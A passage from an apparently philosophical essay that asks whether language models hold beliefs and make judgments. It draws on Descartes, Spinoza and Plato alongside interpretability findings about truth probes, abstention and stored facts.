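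In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) objects for a different reason, because he thinks a model has no concept of truth, whereas bullshitters understand the norm of truth and ignore it.

### Whether a truth signal amounts to a belief

Mácha bases this objection on a broader claim, that models do not properly represent propositions, the claims that sentences state. By a proposition he means a discrete unit that is true or false, that someone could find and change without disturbing other units, and that training or design links to a checkable fact. He argues that a model can avoid falsehoods only if it represents truth, and that it can represent truth only if it represents propositions, because truth is a property of propositions. He cites an experiment by Nicola De Cao and colleagues, in which correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia made it less likely to name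 Moscow as the capital of Russia. If he is right, a model contains nothing that it could affirm or deny, so Descartes's theory cannot apply to it.

But something can be true or false without meeting this definition. People who change one belief may unintentionally disturb others, and each belief is still true or false. Mácha also accepts that models represent simple propositions in patterns spread across many vectors, so he objects to the format of these representations rather than denying that they exist. He claims that the middle layers, where others look for propositions, take shape only in later training. But base models have middle layers without that training, and Orgad and colleagues could detect errors from base models' hidden states.

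Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, also deny that models form beliefs. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, in which nothing internal separates true continuations from false ones. The probing results contradict this for many errors. The random walk describes how a program picks tokens from a set of probabilities, but not how the model computes those probabilities. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model only predicts tokens just because it was pretrained to do so. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, draw a comparison with evolution, which favoured reproduction but still produced people who often track the truth.

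Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal signal belief-like. Each is a matter of degree, and current models meet them only in part:

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right on questions where the model should know the truth | Probes separate simple true and false statements well |
| Coherence | The signal is logically consistent and does not change when someone rephrases a statement | Some probes rank nearly all statements containing "not" the wrong way round |
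| Uniformity | One method of reading the signal works across subjects | Probes often transfer between sets of factual questions, but poorly between different tasks |
| Use | The model relies on the signal in producing its output | Changing the signal has had mixed effects |

The researchers' earlier tests illustrate the problem with coherence. When they added statements containing "not" to a set of common facts, the accuracy of one kind of probe fell from over 80% to 40–60%.

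The standard of use bears most directly on judgment. Marks and Tegmark asked models to label statements as true or false, and shifted the models' hidden states along a direction that a probe had found. The models then tended to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This shows that the signal affected the labels, but a belief should also affect other behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If a researcher shifted its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model that relied on this belief might choose the newspaper instead.

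Even a signal that met all four standards might correspond to evidence rather than assent. A traveller who notices that a tower is far away has a reason to doubt that it is round, but has not judged that it isn't. Similarly, a hidden state could mark "Vienna" as doubtful without being a judgment that Marwick did not die there. If a probe can read a signal that has no effect on what the model does next, that signal is closer to what Descartes assigned to the intellect than to an act of the will.

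### Choosing an answer as a form of assent

When a program samples tokens at random, the selection itself is hard to count as a judgment. In the earlier example, the same final hidden state could lead to Vienna or Bergen, depending on a random number generated outside the network. If the number led to Bergen, it would be odd to say the model had judged that Marwick died there.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but the program still chooses tokens, not statements. A model that outputs "Mos" as the first piece of "Moscow" has not yet affirmed anything. Millière and Buckner report a related argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that there is no reliable way to derive a model's degree of confidence in a proposition from token probabilities.

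The choice between answering and abstaining is more like assent. A model that answers despite internal signs that it can't comes closest to Descartes's description of error, because it gives an answer without adequate grounds when it could have withheld one. In a small test by Hintsanen, a simple instruction to abstain eliminated GPT-4o's unwarranted answers, which supports the claim that some models could have abstained.

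Descartes would also count errors differently from most benchmarks. By his rule, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday correctly is as much at fault as one that guesses wrongly. A model that wrongly names Vienna but accurately reports 40% confidence avoids this fault, because it has offered the city only as its best guess. Descartes allowed people to act on probabilities in everyday life, though not in the search for truth.

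A shifted threshold also looks like a gap between evidence and assent. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every conclusion in the logic task, although its margins mostly ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones. But it could equally have answered YES without accepting every conclusion. People who say yes to every question may believe every statement, or they may just be in the habit of agreeing. We could find out by seeing whether they rely on those statements later. Researchers could similarly give a model a further problem whose solution depends on whether the conclusion is valid, without first asking for a verdict.

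### Whether a model has a separate will

Descartes explained error by a will that reaches further than the intellect. A model is roughly parallel, because it can name any city in answer to a question about Marwick, however little information it has about her. But its evidence and its decision both come from the same hidden states. In a forced choice between YES and NO, the margin that decides the answer and the score of a truth probe on the final state are two weighted sums of the same numbers. Contrasting models with people, Mácha makes the related point that one mechanism generates all of a model's outputs, with no separate part for justification that could succeed or fail.

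Descartes's theory requires that a decision can improve or get worse without a similar change in the evidence, and to some extent a language model's decisions can. Four worked examples almost eliminated Qwen3-0.6B's threshold offset but barely changed how well its margins ranked the conclusions. Laubrock found that instruction tuning made models' answers about authorship less accurate, although probes could still separate human from AI texts. It matters less that the hidden state fixes the decision, because on the most common reading of Descartes, a choice can be free even if something determines it.

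A threshold still falls far short of a will in Descartes's sense. Descartes's thinker withholds judgment because he notices that a particular perception is unclear. The threshold in the logic task was off by the same amount in clear and unclear cases, and it depended on the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

The components that Nguyen and colleagues identified come closer to judging, because they respond differently to answerable and unanswerable questions. However, their contributions are added to those of every other component, and nothing separate from this sum accepts or rejects the result. This is closer to Spinoza's view, in which one idea outweighs another.

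### When nothing marks an answer as doubtful

False associations do not fit the idea of a gap between evidence and assent. Even the best of Cheang and colleagues' probes did poorly at distinguishing errors like giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace from correct answers. A model following Descartes's rule would have to withhold many correct answers to avoid such errors. Arcesilaus raised essentially this objection against the Stoics when he argued that a false impression can be indistinguishable from a true one.

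Descartes could call the association a "materially false" idea, one that provides material for a false judgment. But this puts the original fault in the idea and gives the will little reason to withhold judgment. On Spinoza's simpler account, the model answers "Chicago" because nothing in its hidden state opposes that answer strongly enough, just as a child who thinks only of a winged horse has no idea that rules the horse out. His account also fits a result from Hu and colleagues, in which Claude's errors nearly disappeared when the prompt included full profiles of two scientists. The profiles may have supplied the ideas that had been missing or too weak.

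It is unclear whether a false association misrepresents anything. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a state in a frog's brain that responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Similarly, when a model says Obama was born in Chicago, the state behind that answer may correctly reflect how often his name appears with the city, and it is mistaken only if its function is to represent where he was born.

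Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that models can acquire such functions in later training, which favours internal states that help produce accurate answers. They suggest that the first stage of training can sometimes do this too, though less directly. Cheang and colleagues studied base models, so the case for calling the models' false answers misrepresentations is weaker than it would be for a model trained to be accurate.

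Millière and Buckner describe a way to trace an error to a state that does have such a function. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe classifies the subject as plural, and changing only this part of the hidden state produces the right verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject. A researcher could apply the same test to the answer "Chicago" by shifting only the representation of Obama's birthplace towards Honolulu. If the answer changed to "Honolulu", the representation would be at fault, and we would not need to suppose a bad act of judgment.

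### Acceptance first, rejection later

In the models Nguyen and colleagues studied, support for answering built up through most of the layers and fell only near the end. We might compare this with the Spinozan model Gilbert tested, in which people accept a statement in the process of understanding it and need a further step to reject it. In both cases, an early commitment leads to an error if the later correction is too weak.

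The analogy is loose, however. Layers are stages in a computation, not moments of thought. Researchers calculate the running total at a middle layer, and the model does not act on it as a decision. The total also measures support for answering at all, whereas Gilbert's participants accepted or rejected particular statements. It could be high even if the model favoured no particular city.

Gilbert's evidence came from interrupting people before they could reject a statement. The models in Nguyen and colleagues' study ran all their layers, so the late correction failed because it was too small, not because it was interrupted. Anthropic's researchers found nearly the opposite arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for being unable to answer are active by default and a familiar name suppresses them. None of this evidence supports or undermines Spinoza's own theory, which does not say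 that acceptance comes first in time.

### Stored facts and Plato's birds

Failures of recall resemble Plato's aviary, where a person can own a bird without having it in hand. A model that can complete a Wikipedia passage but answers a plain question about it incorrectly has stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the kings of Nepal until it reached the tenth, much as the aviary's owner might catch one bird after another until he had the right one.

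Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have "tacit knowledge", a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge, such as a database entry that a program looks up, and mere conformity to a rule. Suppose all the cats in a set of pictures have pointy ears and slitted pupils, and the dogs have neither. A program that sorts the pictures correctly conforms to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, whichever feature it uses. It has tacit knowledge of a rule only if an internal structure corresponding to that rule produces its behaviour.

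As evidence that models contain such structures, Budding describes an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edit changed something that influenced several related outputs, not just the answer to one question.

This example also shows why "knowledge" is an awkward word, since nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. Budding acknowledges that the term is controversial because knowledge usually implies a justified true belief. The structure she describes can store a fact or a false association equally well, and it does not require the model to assent to either. A model could therefore have extensive tacit knowledge without ever making a judgment.

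Plato's aviary does not describe guessing well. The person in his example catches eleven, which is something he knows, but a model that answers "Salzburg" only because the sentence needs a city has retrieved no information about Marwick. The aviary better fits Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists, because a model may answer a separate question about each scientist correctly and still choose the wrong one when it has to compare them.

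Plato could not explain why someone would accept the wrong bird after catching it. A language model may accept a wrong answer partly because it normally outputs the answer without checking it first. Gekhman and colleagues found that models ranked candidate answers better when asked to judge them than by their probability of generating them. Checking answers before giving them would therefore reject some of the wrong ones, but models don't normally do this unless training or the prompt leads them to.
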